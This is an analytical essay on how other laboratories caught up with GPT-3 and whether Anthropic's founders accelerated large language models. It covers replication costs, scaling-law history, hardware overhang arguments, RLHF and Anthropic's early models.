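Copying GPT-3 had become much cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million for GPT-3 and Meta $1.7 million for OPT-175B. An outside estimate at the time of GPT-3 had put OpenAI's cost at $4.6 million. Most of the saving came from newer chips. Each of Meta's GPUs performed 147 trillion operations a second, six times as many as each of OpenAI's. These estimates leave out the experiments before the final run. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says those can use ten times as much computing power as the run itself.

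### Volunteers, public money and free software

OpenAI had not released the software that split GPT-3 across its chips, but Nvidia provided a substitute, Megatron-LM. Nvidia first published it in September 2019, alongside a language model based on GPT-2. In April 2021 Nvidia's researchers and their colleagues explained how to combine several ways of splitting a model so that thousands of GPUs could train it together. Cottier found that the code for OPT-175B, Jurassic-1 and BLOOM drew heavily on Megatron-LM.

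EleutherAI's code did too. EleutherAI was a group of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3 and release it to everyone. Its founders included Connor Leahy, the student who had copied GPT-2. The group trained several models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, then GPT-J, with 6 billion, in 2021, and finished GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in January 2022. It released them all for free, but none was as good as the full GPT-3.

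The volunteers mainly lacked chips. Google lent them some, and later CoreWeave, a new cloud-computing company, let them use its GPUs for free because it wanted someone to test the hardware. They spent none of their own money on computing. Sid Black, who did more than anyone else on GPT-NeoX-20B, estimated a 40% to 50% chance that they could have matched GPT-3 with enough GPUs. Cottier thought this was too optimistic but put the chance above 20%.

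EleutherAI's experience gives some idea of how much the published details of GPT-3 helped other laboratories. The group copied GPT-3's training settings without testing alternatives, which Cottier, of Rethink Priorities, estimates saved about a month. The lack of public training code delayed the group by about two months, and the lack of ready-made training text by another four weeks. Meta had more engineers, and the lack of code probably delayed it by only two weeks. These figures are all Cottier's guesses, with wide ranges, but it makes sense that secrecy about code would hurt a small group more than a large company.

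The volunteers also asked for advice. Stella Biderman, another leader of the project, told Cottier that they had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. This is a rare documented case of Anthropic's staff helping outsiders with a large model, though they were one source among several. Biderman added that in the end the group made its best guess about the settings and probably got a bit lucky.

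BLOOM came from BigScience, a larger collaboration started by the AI company Hugging Face. French research agencies paid for about €3 million of time on a public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a much smoother run than Meta's, with one or two GPU failures a week and a single jump in the loss, from which the model recovered quickly. The team took its settings from its own experiments and from the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws. It also used a 16-bit number format with a much wider range than Meta's, which avoids most of the trouble with loss scaling. Google's chips had long supported that format, and by 2022 Nvidia's did as well. Because of this change in hardware, teams in 2022 no longer needed some of the know-how they had needed in 2020.

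By withholding GPT-3, OpenAI gave some groups a reason to make a model that anybody could study. Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models* describes EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience as part of a reaction against the closed policies of OpenAI and DeepMind.

### Naver built one with no known link to OpenAI

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine. In May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, it announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model with 204 billion parameters. The company had brought in a new supercomputer in October 2020, so it could have begun training at about the same time as DeepMind.

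No public account connects anyone on Naver's project with OpenAI. Naver's researchers had the GPT-3 paper, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 1,024 A100 GPUs. They still had to solve some problems themselves, such as designing a way to divide text into tokens that suited Korean, whose words carry strings of grammatical endings.

The quality of the largest HyperCLOVA model is uncertain. Naver said it trained the model on 560 billion tokens, which by the usual formula means about 7 × 10²³ operations, twice as many as GPT-3. One database lists a tenth of that. Naver's detailed paper covers models only up to 82 billion parameters, and Cottier was just 50% confident that the largest HyperCLOVA was as capable as GPT-3. Even so, Naver, which was worth far less than Google, built a model of this kind within a year, apparently using published methods, bought hardware and its own staff.

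### What Cottier's study measured

Cottier's study is the most thorough attempt to explain how other laboratories caught up. He examined nine models in detail and classed seven as similar to GPT-3, meaning that they predicted text, used all their parameters for each token and took at least 10²³ operations to train. He used papers and other public sources, and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience with large language models.

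He reports that, after May 2020, it took seven months for someone to train a better model than GPT-3 and 23 months for someone to deliberately copy GPT-3 and share the result with other researchers. The 23-month figure depends on counting OPT-175B as GPT-3's equal, which he later doubted, so the real delay was probably longer.

He thinks the biggest obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right expertise. Compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries on a typical project. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the most helpful factor, followed by donated computing time and then open software. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. He thinks they lacked only the insight into how useful such models would be and how predictable the gains from scale were.

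Salaries understate what expertise was worth, because skilled people also waste less computing time. Cottier built a simple model of this:

$$B = \frac{K \times Q \times r \times D}{U}$$

*B* is the total computing budget, and *Q* is the number of operations in the final run. *r* is the list price of an operation if chips run at full speed, and *D* is the fraction of that price the team pays. *U* is the share of full speed the team achieves. *K* is the compute for the whole project, including tests and failures, divided by the compute for the final run. For GPT-3 at 2022 prices, *Q* × *r* is about $820,000. Here are two of his illustrative cases.

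| | Leading laboratory | Small team with some experience |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total compute compared with final run (*K*) | 2 | 5 |
| Share of full speed (*U*) | 50% | 30% |
| Share of list price paid (*D*) | 30% | 63% |
| Budget needed (*B*) | $1.0 million | $8.6 million |

Owning its chips cuts the leading laboratory's costs by about half, and fewer failures and faster code cut the rest to a quarter. By these figures, an experienced team could save several million dollars on a copy of GPT-3. That was a lot of money for a start-up but very little for Google, which could afford the mistakes. The values are guesses, however, and Cottier admits that the real relationship between experience and speed isn't this simple.

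He also estimated how much GPT-3 sped up other laboratories' work. He first estimated when people might have expected a model that used so much compute. Extending the average trend gave a date 25 months after GPT-3 appeared, while allowing for the unusually large models that regularly exceed the trend gave 2 months. One researcher's remark suggested 12. He weighted these at 30%, 50% and 20%, for an average of 11 months. After considering what his interviewees had told him, he estimated that GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a range from 1 to 18. The 11-month average deserves little confidence, because reasonable methods gave answers as far apart as 2 and 25 months.

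The study considers publication, deliberate copying, small improvements on earlier work and independent discovery, but not hiring, which is a more serious gap for judging Anthropic's influence. It also leaves out leaks and espionage. Cottier treats expertise as something a project has or lacks, and doesn't trace where it came from. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, was also among the many people who commented on the work.

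### How the knowledge travelled

Published results are the best-supported explanation. Teams on three continents adopted OpenAI's design, its settings or its figure of 300 billion training tokens, and acknowledged this in their papers. Several also repeated OpenAI's mistake of favoring model size over training data, which would have been unlikely if they had worked everything out independently.

The effect of the papers is harder to separate from the effect of the demonstration. Cottier, Irving and Hao all report that seeing GPT-3 succeed persuaded managers or researchers to act. OpenAI released its results, method and API within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how quickly DeepMind or Naver would have moved if they had seen what GPT-3 could do without the details of how it was made.

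Four of the nine projects in the table employed someone who had worked at OpenAI. Irving had left in 2019, and Child, Luan and Zhang didn't come through Anthropic either. So other laboratories could get some of OpenAI's know-how by hiring, whether or not the founders stayed. But author lists don't show what these people taught their colleagues, and the papers don't record what researchers told friends at other companies. Projects that failed for lack of know-how would also mostly be missing from the public record.

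Later models suggest that laboratories can catch up without detailed publications. Cottier later studied the question at the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that the best freely downloadable models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed its reasoning model o1. R1 performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests, although OpenAI had published very little about how it trained o1. These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they aren't directly comparable to the delays after GPT-3. By then rivals also had far more experience, had open models to build on, and could train on text generated by competitors' models. They had none of these advantages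 in 2020, so OpenAI's papers mattered more then.

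## Would large language models have arrived as soon without this group?

Large language models would have arrived without the people who founded Anthropic, but a model of GPT-3's size would probably have come six months to two years later. By early 2020 other researchers had shown that neural networks improve predictably with scale, and Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were training bigger language models. None of them had yet chosen to spend as much as OpenAI did on a single large model, and Dario Amodei was the person who pressed OpenAI to do it.

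If these people had done no scaling work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, Ilya Sutskever, Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Greg Brockman would still have been there, and chips would still have got cheaper.

### Scaling laws before OpenAI's

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published power laws for language models in December 2017, two years before OpenAI did. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they took good existing networks for four kinds of task and trained them on random portions of a dataset, each about twice as large as the last. For each portion, they searched for the size of network that made the fewest errors on new examples. This took roughly 50 years of GPU time, spread over many chips.

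In every task the error followed

$$\varepsilon = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

where *m* is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls.

| Task | Exponent β | Error after ten times the data, as a share of its old value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 86% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 81% |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 74% |
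| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 50% |
| Recognising photographs | −0.309 | 49% |

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, so language models improved much more slowly than expected, but just as regularly. Two quite different network designs had almost the same exponent for predicting words. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that adding data and enlarging the model was a less risky way to make progress than looking for new designs. One of the few earlier examples they cited was Deep Speech 2, the system Amodei had worked on at Baidu.

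In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, some of the same researchers (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) then extended the curves to find how large a language model would have to be to come close to the estimated limit of how well anyone can predict English. They projected that a model that predicts words would need 77 billion words of text and 23.8 billion parameters. One that predicts characters would need 146 billion parameters, not far from GPT-3's 175 billion.

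On a single chip, one pass through the text would take about 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model. Baidu's researchers planned how to split a more efficient version of the word model across 2,048 chips, cutting a pass to about a week. The plan assumed LSTMs, the older design that transformers were replacing, and Baidu doesn't seem to have built the model. The paper also cites a Google project whose researchers wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. Researchers at several companies could therefore imagine a model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI trained one.

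In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put model size and data into one formula:

$$\varepsilon(m,n) = a\,n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta} + c$$

In their notation, *n* is the amount of data, *m* is the number of parameters and *c* is the error that no model can avoid. They added a correction for models too small to do better than guessing. DeepMind used a formula of the same shape in 2022 when it corrected OpenAI's rule for dividing compute.

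Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT, Harvard and York University tested the formula on six collections of images and three of text. They fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full model's parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and then predicted the error at full size. The predictions for photographs and Wikipedia text were off by less than 5% on average. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters, less than a thirtieth as many as GPT-2, and was trained on only 100 million words.

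Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the Baidu research as perhaps the closest to their own. They extended the measurements to transformers with 1.5 billion parameters, added training compute as a third quantity, and gave a rule for spending a fixed amount of it. The Baidu group had asked which model size best suited a given dataset. Its result for models that predict words implies that a model ten times larger needs about 28 times more text, while OpenAI's fit implies 5.5 times more. DeepMind later recommended ten times more text when choosing how to spend a fixed compute budget, so Baidu's figure was too high and OpenAI's too low, although the groups were asking slightly different questions.

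The idea that scale brings predictable gains therefore didn't depend on Anthropic's founders. They added practical advice that favoured training a very large model, and evidence from models large enough that a company might act on it. Someone else would probably have plotted the same curves for large transformers within a year or two, because the method was public and models were already growing.

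### The large models that came before GPT-3

Four language models larger than GPT-2 came out between September 2019 and February 2020.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters, billions | Training text | Compute, 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 | 174 GB | 0.08 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 | About 750 GB | 0.4 |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 | 40 billion words | 1.1 |
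| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 | Similar to Nvidia's | 0.16 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 570 GB of web pages, plus books and other sources | 3.1 |

The compute figures for Nvidia's and Microsoft's models are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. Patterson and colleagues estimated the figures for Google's models.

In *Megatron-LM* (2019), Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues split each layer of their model across eight GPUs and used 512 in total. The model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, was 66.5%, compared with GPT-2's 63.2%. They also found that BERT, Google's model for analysing text, got worse as it grew. After they rearranged some steps inside each layer, larger versions did better.

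*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google's researchers created T5 by systematically comparing many training methods and scaling up the best ones to 11 billion parameters. They also released their code, models and training text. *mT5* (2020) reports that the text was about 750 gigabytes, all from the web archive Common Crawl. T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, so it was less suited than GPT-2 to open-ended writing.

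Google trained Meena, its small but costly chatbot, on social-media conversations, as *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) explains.

Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). Its engineers used Nvidia's code and their own DeepSpeed software, which stores the training data for each parameter more efficiently. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* reports that this combination needed 256 GPUs for a job that took 1,024 with Nvidia's code alone. The company wrote that it was following a trend of larger language models giving better results. OpenAI had published its scaling laws only weeks earlier, too late to have inspired the project.

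At least three of the Baidu researchers who first measured scaling went on to help build large language models. Mostofa Patwary went to Nvidia and worked on Megatron-LM, while Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou went to Google and worked on T5.

The largest published model grew about elevenfold in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters around January 2021, eight months after GPT-3. This is a rough estimate, because a larger model also needs more computation for each token, and the trend covers only one year.

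Nvidia and Microsoft copied GPT-2's design, so a later or smaller GPT-2 might have slowed them down too. Google's two models are better evidence of what would have happened without this group, because Google had invented the transformer and was already using large versions of it.

### The argument that nobody else was ready

Some critics in the AI safety community argue that the founders brought ChatGPT forward by years. They rely heavily on Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, in which she concludes that other companies and investors did not commit unlimited money to scaling until ChatGPT appeared. Some parts of their argument fit the dates better than others.

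Seven months before GPT-3, Google trained T5 on more web text than OpenAI kept from Common Crawl, and most web pages are under copyright. This contradicts critics who say that no other company was prepared to train a transformer on so much text and that Google avoided copyrighted material. GPT-3's two large collections of books were more unusual, but they supplied only about 16% of its training. By February 2020 Google had the text and had used over a third as much compute as GPT-3 needed, and Microsoft had a 17-billion-parameter model, but nobody had yet combined the text, compute and model size in one project.

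The critics have a stronger case that Google's leaders held back even after GPT-3, as Hao's account of Jeff Dean's rejected proposal suggests. Google trained PaLM well before ChatGPT, but after GPT-3, so its training doesn't show whether Google would have built such a large model first.

Hao makes a similar point about China. A Chinese researcher told her that no team there could have raised $1 billion for the technology without a clear account of what it would do. Huawei and its partners announced a model with more parameters than GPT-3 in April 2021, long before ChatGPT, but they too were following OpenAI. These cases suggest that companies would copy a success but were reluctant to pay for the first attempt.

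The critics also argue that without GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested its $1 billion, and OpenAI would then have lacked the supercomputer for GPT-3. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last holdout. He was unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing and robotics and wanted a system that could read books and answer scientific questions. In April 2019 a few researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which won him over just enough for the deal to go ahead.

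Microsoft's emails show another motive. On 12 June 2019 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, about OpenAI. Confino (2024) reported that competitors' progress had made Scott "very, very worried". According to Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*, Scott complained that Microsoft had struggled to train a model with 340 million parameters while Google had moved on to larger ones. He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained why he wanted the deal (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*).

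The two accounts are compatible. Scott and Nadella, who were running the deal, wanted to catch up with Google, and the GPT-2 demonstration may have removed Gates's objection. Microsoft would probably have invested without the demonstration, perhaps later or on worse terms, because Scott and Nadella's reason had little to do with GPT-2.

Even if the whole argument were right, it would mainly be about OpenAI. The critics' estimate of "at least a few years" is for the effect of OpenAI as a whole, including Sam Altman's fundraising and Sutskever's research. Amodei and his colleagues were responsible for only part of that effect.

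### What would OpenAI have done without them?

Radford had already built GPT-1 without the founders, and he and Sutskever would almost certainly have tried a larger version, though its size and timing are less certain. Hao writes that Radford gathered a larger and more varied dataset for GPT-2 while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively bigger models. By that account, the safety researchers were more involved than the order of names on the GPT-2 paper suggests. Many people at OpenAI had doubted that language was a promising route to general intelligence until GPT-2 made them reconsider.

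The best evidence that the group sped things up is Hao's account of what happened next. OpenAI had already made a modestly larger GPT-2, but Amodei wanted to train a single model on all 10,000 GPUs in Microsoft's new supercomputer. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued for growing the models gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei replied that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and delay the release, to have more time before others caught up.

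Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed him. All three would have been at OpenAI without him, and each had his own reason to want a big model: Sutskever believed in scaling transformers, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman liked large bets. But they would have had no research director insisting on a hundredfold jump, and no forecast from Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish that the loss would keep falling.

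Without the group, OpenAI might well have trained a model with 10 or 20 billion parameters in 2020, and one of GPT-3's size only after seeing the results. OpenAI took 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so an intermediate model could easily have added most of a year. Brockman would have made up for some of the loss, since he wanted to work on language models and the Amodeis had kept him from doing so. This is a guess about people's choices, and the delay would have been shorter if Sutskever had insisted on going straight to GPT-3's size.

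### How soon could a rival have afforded it?

If OpenAI had been slower, another company might have got there first. A simple calculation shows how long a rival might have had to wait for the price to come down. Suppose a training run costs *R* times what the rival will spend, and its cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. The rival can afford the run after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

years. As an illustration, if the run costs ten times the rival's budget and costs fall threefold a year, the wait is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. After one year the run costs 3.3 times the budget, and after two years it costs 1.1 times.

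There are several ways to choose *g*. Under Moore's law, costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, but the prices of real training runs fell faster. Rethink Priorities estimates that OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, cost a seventh as much to train as the original, about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper. That is roughly a threefold drop each year, although it relies on just two estimates.

A third approach also allows for growing budgets. From 2012 to 2022, the compute used in large training runs doubled about every 5.7 months, growing 4.3-fold a year. This growth reflects both cheaper computing and companies' willingness to spend more.

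The computing budget is easier to estimate, because companies had already shown how much computation they would use for a language model. GPT-3 took 2.8 times as much computation as Google's Meena and about 20 times as much as Microsoft's Turing-NLG. The table gives the wait in years.

| Yearly improvement | Illustration, 10 times the budget | Google, 2.8 times | Microsoft, 20 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
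| 1.4-fold, Moore's law | 6.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| 3-fold, GPT-3 to OPT-175B | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 4.3-fold, growth in large runs | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

At the two faster rates, Google could have matched GPT-3's compute between September and December 2020 without any unusual increase in spending. Microsoft would have taken until 2022 if it had paid only for its own models and not OpenAI's.

Better software shortens the wait. Microsoft reported that DeepSpeed cut training time to a third. A one-off saving of that size would have closed Google's gap. It would reduce a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold, shortening the wait in the illustration from 2.1 years to 1.1.

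Losing the founders' research could lengthen the wait. A rival without the 65% saving in compute that Kaplan and colleagues calculated would need 2.9 times as much, which would extend the wait in the illustration to just over three years.

That probably overstates the value of the advice. Nvidia had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model on about 157 billion tokens, counting repeated text. That is 19 tokens per parameter, close to DeepMind's later ratio of 20. So at least one rival was not wasting 65% of its compute. Google's Meena is a better example of the waste that Kaplan and colleagues had in mind.

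The calculation estimates when a company could have paid for GPT-3, and Google could have done so almost immediately. The figures for Google are close to Ben Cottier's average estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months ahead of the trend. But Google's managers would also have needed to want such a model, and neither method can predict when they would have approved the money.

### Would cheaper chips have made up for the delay?

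A late start delays later models less than it delays the first. If the cost of computation falls threefold a year, a company that starts two years late can buy nine times as much for the same money. It could copy GPT-3 cheaply and train a larger model almost immediately. People in AI safety call this stock of unused computing capacity a hardware overhang. The term appears in OpenAI's 2021 research road map, according to *Gods and Demons*.

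Some people at OpenAI took the overhang as a reason to scale early. They argued that starting sooner would let society see AI improve in smaller steps, whereas waiting could lead to a sudden jump when someone finally used the cheap chips. Paul Christiano has written that this was a common argument there in the early days. He thinks the effect was real and guesses that it mattered more than all the extra safety research people could have done if AI had developed more slowly.

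Critics reply that laboratories' own spending helps make chips cheaper. When a laboratory buys thousands of GPUs, Nvidia has a reason to make more, and Microsoft builds more data centres. If laboratories had waited, demand would have been lower, and they would have had less spare capacity to use when catching up. Critics also point out that anyone in a race can use this argument to justify going faster, and that it assumes powerful AI will arrive whatever people do.

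The point about demand is much stronger for the years after ChatGPT, when companies rushed to buy chips, than for 2020. GPT-3 needed one large machine, and Nvidia already sold GPUs for many other purposes. The point applies better to software. Nvidia wrote Megatron-LM and Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed because they wanted to train very large models. If interest in those models had come later, some of the savings from this software would have come later too. So cheaper computing would probably have made up only part of a delay.

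Whether early scaling was good for safety is a separate question. Someone could accept that a one-year delay in GPT-3 would have shrunk to a few months by GPT-4 and still think those months would have been useful for safety.

### Did work on human feedback bring ChatGPT forward?

Critics also fault the group because Amodei and Tom Brown helped Christiano develop RLHF, which OpenAI used to turn its language models into ChatGPT.

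In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He thought RLHF had added little to the commercial value of language models, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. In imitation learning, a model trains on good answers written by people.

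One reader, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The reader wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The reader guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI progress as much as about $10 billion of extra research investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

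Another commenter thought RLHF would probably have been developed without Christiano's group. John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning, the broader field to which RLHF belongs, and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The commenter argued that Schulman would have found the same method or something equally good.

The $10 billion is a guess about ChatGPT as a whole, and ChatGPT differed from the original GPT-3 in more than RLHF. It used a newer model, and anyone could try it for free in a simple chat window. Crediting RLHF with the whole effect also means assuming that a chatbot trained by imitation would have failed to attract the public. Christiano had an obvious interest in playing down the harm, but the commenter's point about Schulman doesn't depend on trusting Christiano.

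The founders' own effect was probably smaller still. Christiano supplied much of the original thinking behind RLHF, and OpenAI kept most of its experience with the method when the founders left. But Schulman's interest in language models depended on GPT-3, so a later GPT-3 might have delayed ChatGPT even if nobody needed the founders' help with RLHF.

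## Did founding Anthropic spread scaling knowledge further?

Founding Anthropic created one more company that could train large language models, and people who had never worked at OpenAI learned how to train them there. There is little evidence that other laboratories had learned much about scaling from Anthropic by March 2023, when it launched its chatbot, Claude. The founding probably had more effect on the timing of ChatGPT. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and did not need Anthropic's know-how to do so.

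### What else could the group have done?

OpenAI had already published a description of GPT-3 by December 2020. How much the founders spread scaling knowledge by starting Anthropic depends on what they would have done instead.

If Anthropic's founders had stayed, OpenAI would have had Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and the others for GPT-4, and their experience would have remained inside one company, though probably not permanently. Ilya Sutskever left and started a rival in 2024, Mira Murati launched hers in 2025, and California law would have let the Anthropic group do the same at any time. Staying would most likely have delayed the spread of their know-how by a few years.

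The founders could have given up large models, and Kaplan could have gone back to physics full time. Founding Anthropic looks most important compared with this alternative, because no other laboratory would have gained their skills. But they seem unlikely to have left AI, since they spent 2020 discussing how many GPUs they needed.

They could also have joined DeepMind, where Dario Amodei considered taking a job in 2019. A move that year might have changed GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained. By the end of 2020, DeepMind was already training Gopher. It had far more computing power than a new company, but it might have made less use of the group's know-how, since employers tend to learn less from new hires when they are committed to their own methods. Compared with this alternative, founding Anthropic changed where the knowledge went but had little effect on whether it left OpenAI.

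### What did Anthropic build first?

In his 2021 founding plan, Amodei described a safety laboratory of about 50 people and estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, according to 龙. 量子位 adds that the group meant to stay small by hiring only very able people. But a laboratory that expects to spend $10 billion needs very rich backers or something to sell, and either one makes it hard to stay small.

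Anthropic's first large models appeared in its December 2021 paper on a general language assistant. Askell and colleagues trained seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each on 400 billion tokens. The largest compares with GPT-3 as follows.

| | GPT-3 | Anthropic's largest model in 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 52 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 400 billion |
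| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| Text it can take into account, in tokens | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Training compute, in operations | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

Within a year of leaving OpenAI with no chips or data, the group had therefore written or assembled the software for a training run about 40% as large as GPT-3's. This is the best evidence that its members could use their expertise outside OpenAI.

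The new models kept GPT-3's proportions. Askell and colleagues fixed the width of each model at 128 times the number of layers, the same ratio as in GPT-3. That makes it easy to work out the shape of Anthropic's models, because a transformer with *n* layers and width *d* has about 12*nd*² parameters outside its embedding table. Substituting *d* = 128*n* gives

$$N \approx 12 \times n \times (128n)^2 = 196{,}608\,n^3$$

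With 64 layers, the formula gives 51.5 billion parameters, so the largest model must have had 64 layers and a width of 8,192.

However, the balance between model size and training text had changed. Scaling GPT-3 down to this compute budget by the founders' own 2020 rule would have produced a model with about 89 billion parameters, trained on about 234 billion tokens. The ratio DeepMind recommended in March 2022 would have produced one with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 645 billion tokens. Anthropic's choice was roughly halfway between the two. Its researchers may have begun to doubt the 2020 rule, or just wanted a model that was cheap to run and experiment on. They trained all seven models on the same amount of text, which suggests that they weren't trying to find the best balance for each size.

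### Turning a language model into an assistant

Askell and colleagues used these models to study how to make an assistant "helpful, honest, and harmless". They trained every version at several sizes and plotted the results, as the founders had done at OpenAI, but measured behaviour as well as loss.

To begin, two of the researchers wrote a prompt of 14 imaginary conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put it before each user's question. The model continued in the same manner and often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request. The prompt made small models worse at tasks such as programming, probably because the extra text interfered with the task, but it had almost no such effect on the largest ones.

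A prompt of that length takes up more than half of the text the model can consider. So the researchers trained a copy of the model to behave as if it had read the prompt when it hadn't. If *C* is the prompt and *X* is the text that follows, they minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_X P(X \mid C)\,\ln\frac{P(X \mid C)}{P_\theta(X)}$$

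Here *P*(*X*|*C*) is the probability the original model gives *X* with the prompt, and *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*X*) is the probability the copy gives *X* without it. Suppose only two replies are possible, and the prompted model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the copy gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. Training reduces the divergence towards zero, where both models give the same probabilities.

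The group also compared imitation learning with preference modelling. In preference modelling, the first half of RLHF, a model learns to tell better answers from worse ones. It did much better than imitation learning when answers could be ranked from poor to excellent, as with summaries of an article. It had almost no advantage when answers were either right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails.

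Preference models need many human judgments, which are expensive. To reduce that need, Askell and colleagues first trained their models on public data, using votes from Reddit and the question site Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reversed as vandalism. The large models then learned more from the same small set of human comparisons, with clear gains from as few as 500 pairs.

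### What could other laboratories learn from the papers?

Anthropic's researchers published the sizes of their models, how much text they trained them on and its main sources: filtered web pages, books from the internet and smaller collections. About 10% of the text was Python code. The researchers also put their prompt online and shared their tests of the assistant's behaviour. Anthropic did not release the models, its training software or the text itself.

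Anthropic's paper added little for a laboratory that wanted to train a large model. OpenAI had already published more about GPT-3, and DeepMind's Gopher paper, published the same month as Anthropic's, had far more about the engineering. A careful reader might have noticed that the researchers who worked out the 2020 scaling laws were now using more text per parameter. That would have been a useful hint three months before DeepMind published its correction to those laws, but there is no evidence that anyone acted on it.

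Anthropic's 2022 papers continued in the same direction. In April, Yuntao Bai and colleagues described training the 52-billion-parameter model and smaller ones with human feedback. They found that a model's score from the preference model rose roughly with the square root of its divergence from the starting model, so doubling the improvement required about four times the divergence. In December, the company described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, so that people have to label fewer harmful answers.

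In a 2022 paper directly about scaling, Danny Hernandez and his co-authors trained models on text in which a small part appeared many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of the training text, a model with 800 million parameters did only as well as one half its size. Any laboratory assembling a training set could use that result, which was a good reason to remove duplicates thoroughly.

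At least one thing Anthropic published went into a competitor's model. Bai and colleagues released the human comparisons they had collected, and in 2023 Meta used them, along with comparisons published by OpenAI and others, to train the preference models for Llama 2. This is knowledge about making assistants, though, and Meta already knew how to train very large models when Anthropic released the data.

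Most of these papers would probably have had close equivalents if the group had stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper covered much of the same material as Bai's and appeared a month earlier. OpenAI might not have shared the comparison data, because it had a product to protect. If so, founding Anthropic made some knowledge more public than it would otherwise have been.

In February 2022, Deep Ganguli and others at Anthropic wrote that a model's loss falls predictably with scale, while particular skills appear unpredictably. They thought the predictable fall in loss was one reason companies were developing large models so quickly. Anthropic therefore probably knew how competitors might use the scaling results it published later.

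### The people who learned there

Within a year of its founding, Anthropic had begun passing on its tacit knowledge to new people. Its December 2021 paper has 22 authors. Twelve are among the 13 people Howie Lempel listed as moving from OpenAI, and the other ten did not make that move. The paper names three core contributors to infrastructure: Tom Henighan and Nicholas Joseph, who had come from OpenAI, and Andy Jones, who had not. Jones had already published scaling laws for programs that play the board game Hex, so Anthropic was hiring people who had learned part of the subject from public papers.

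Anthropic had about 50 people by the summer of 2022 and about 160 a year later. Not all of them trained models, but the number with some experience of a large training run must have been well above the handful who had brought that experience from OpenAI. If that group had stayed, OpenAI would have taught new people too, so only part of this increase is due to Anthropic's founding.

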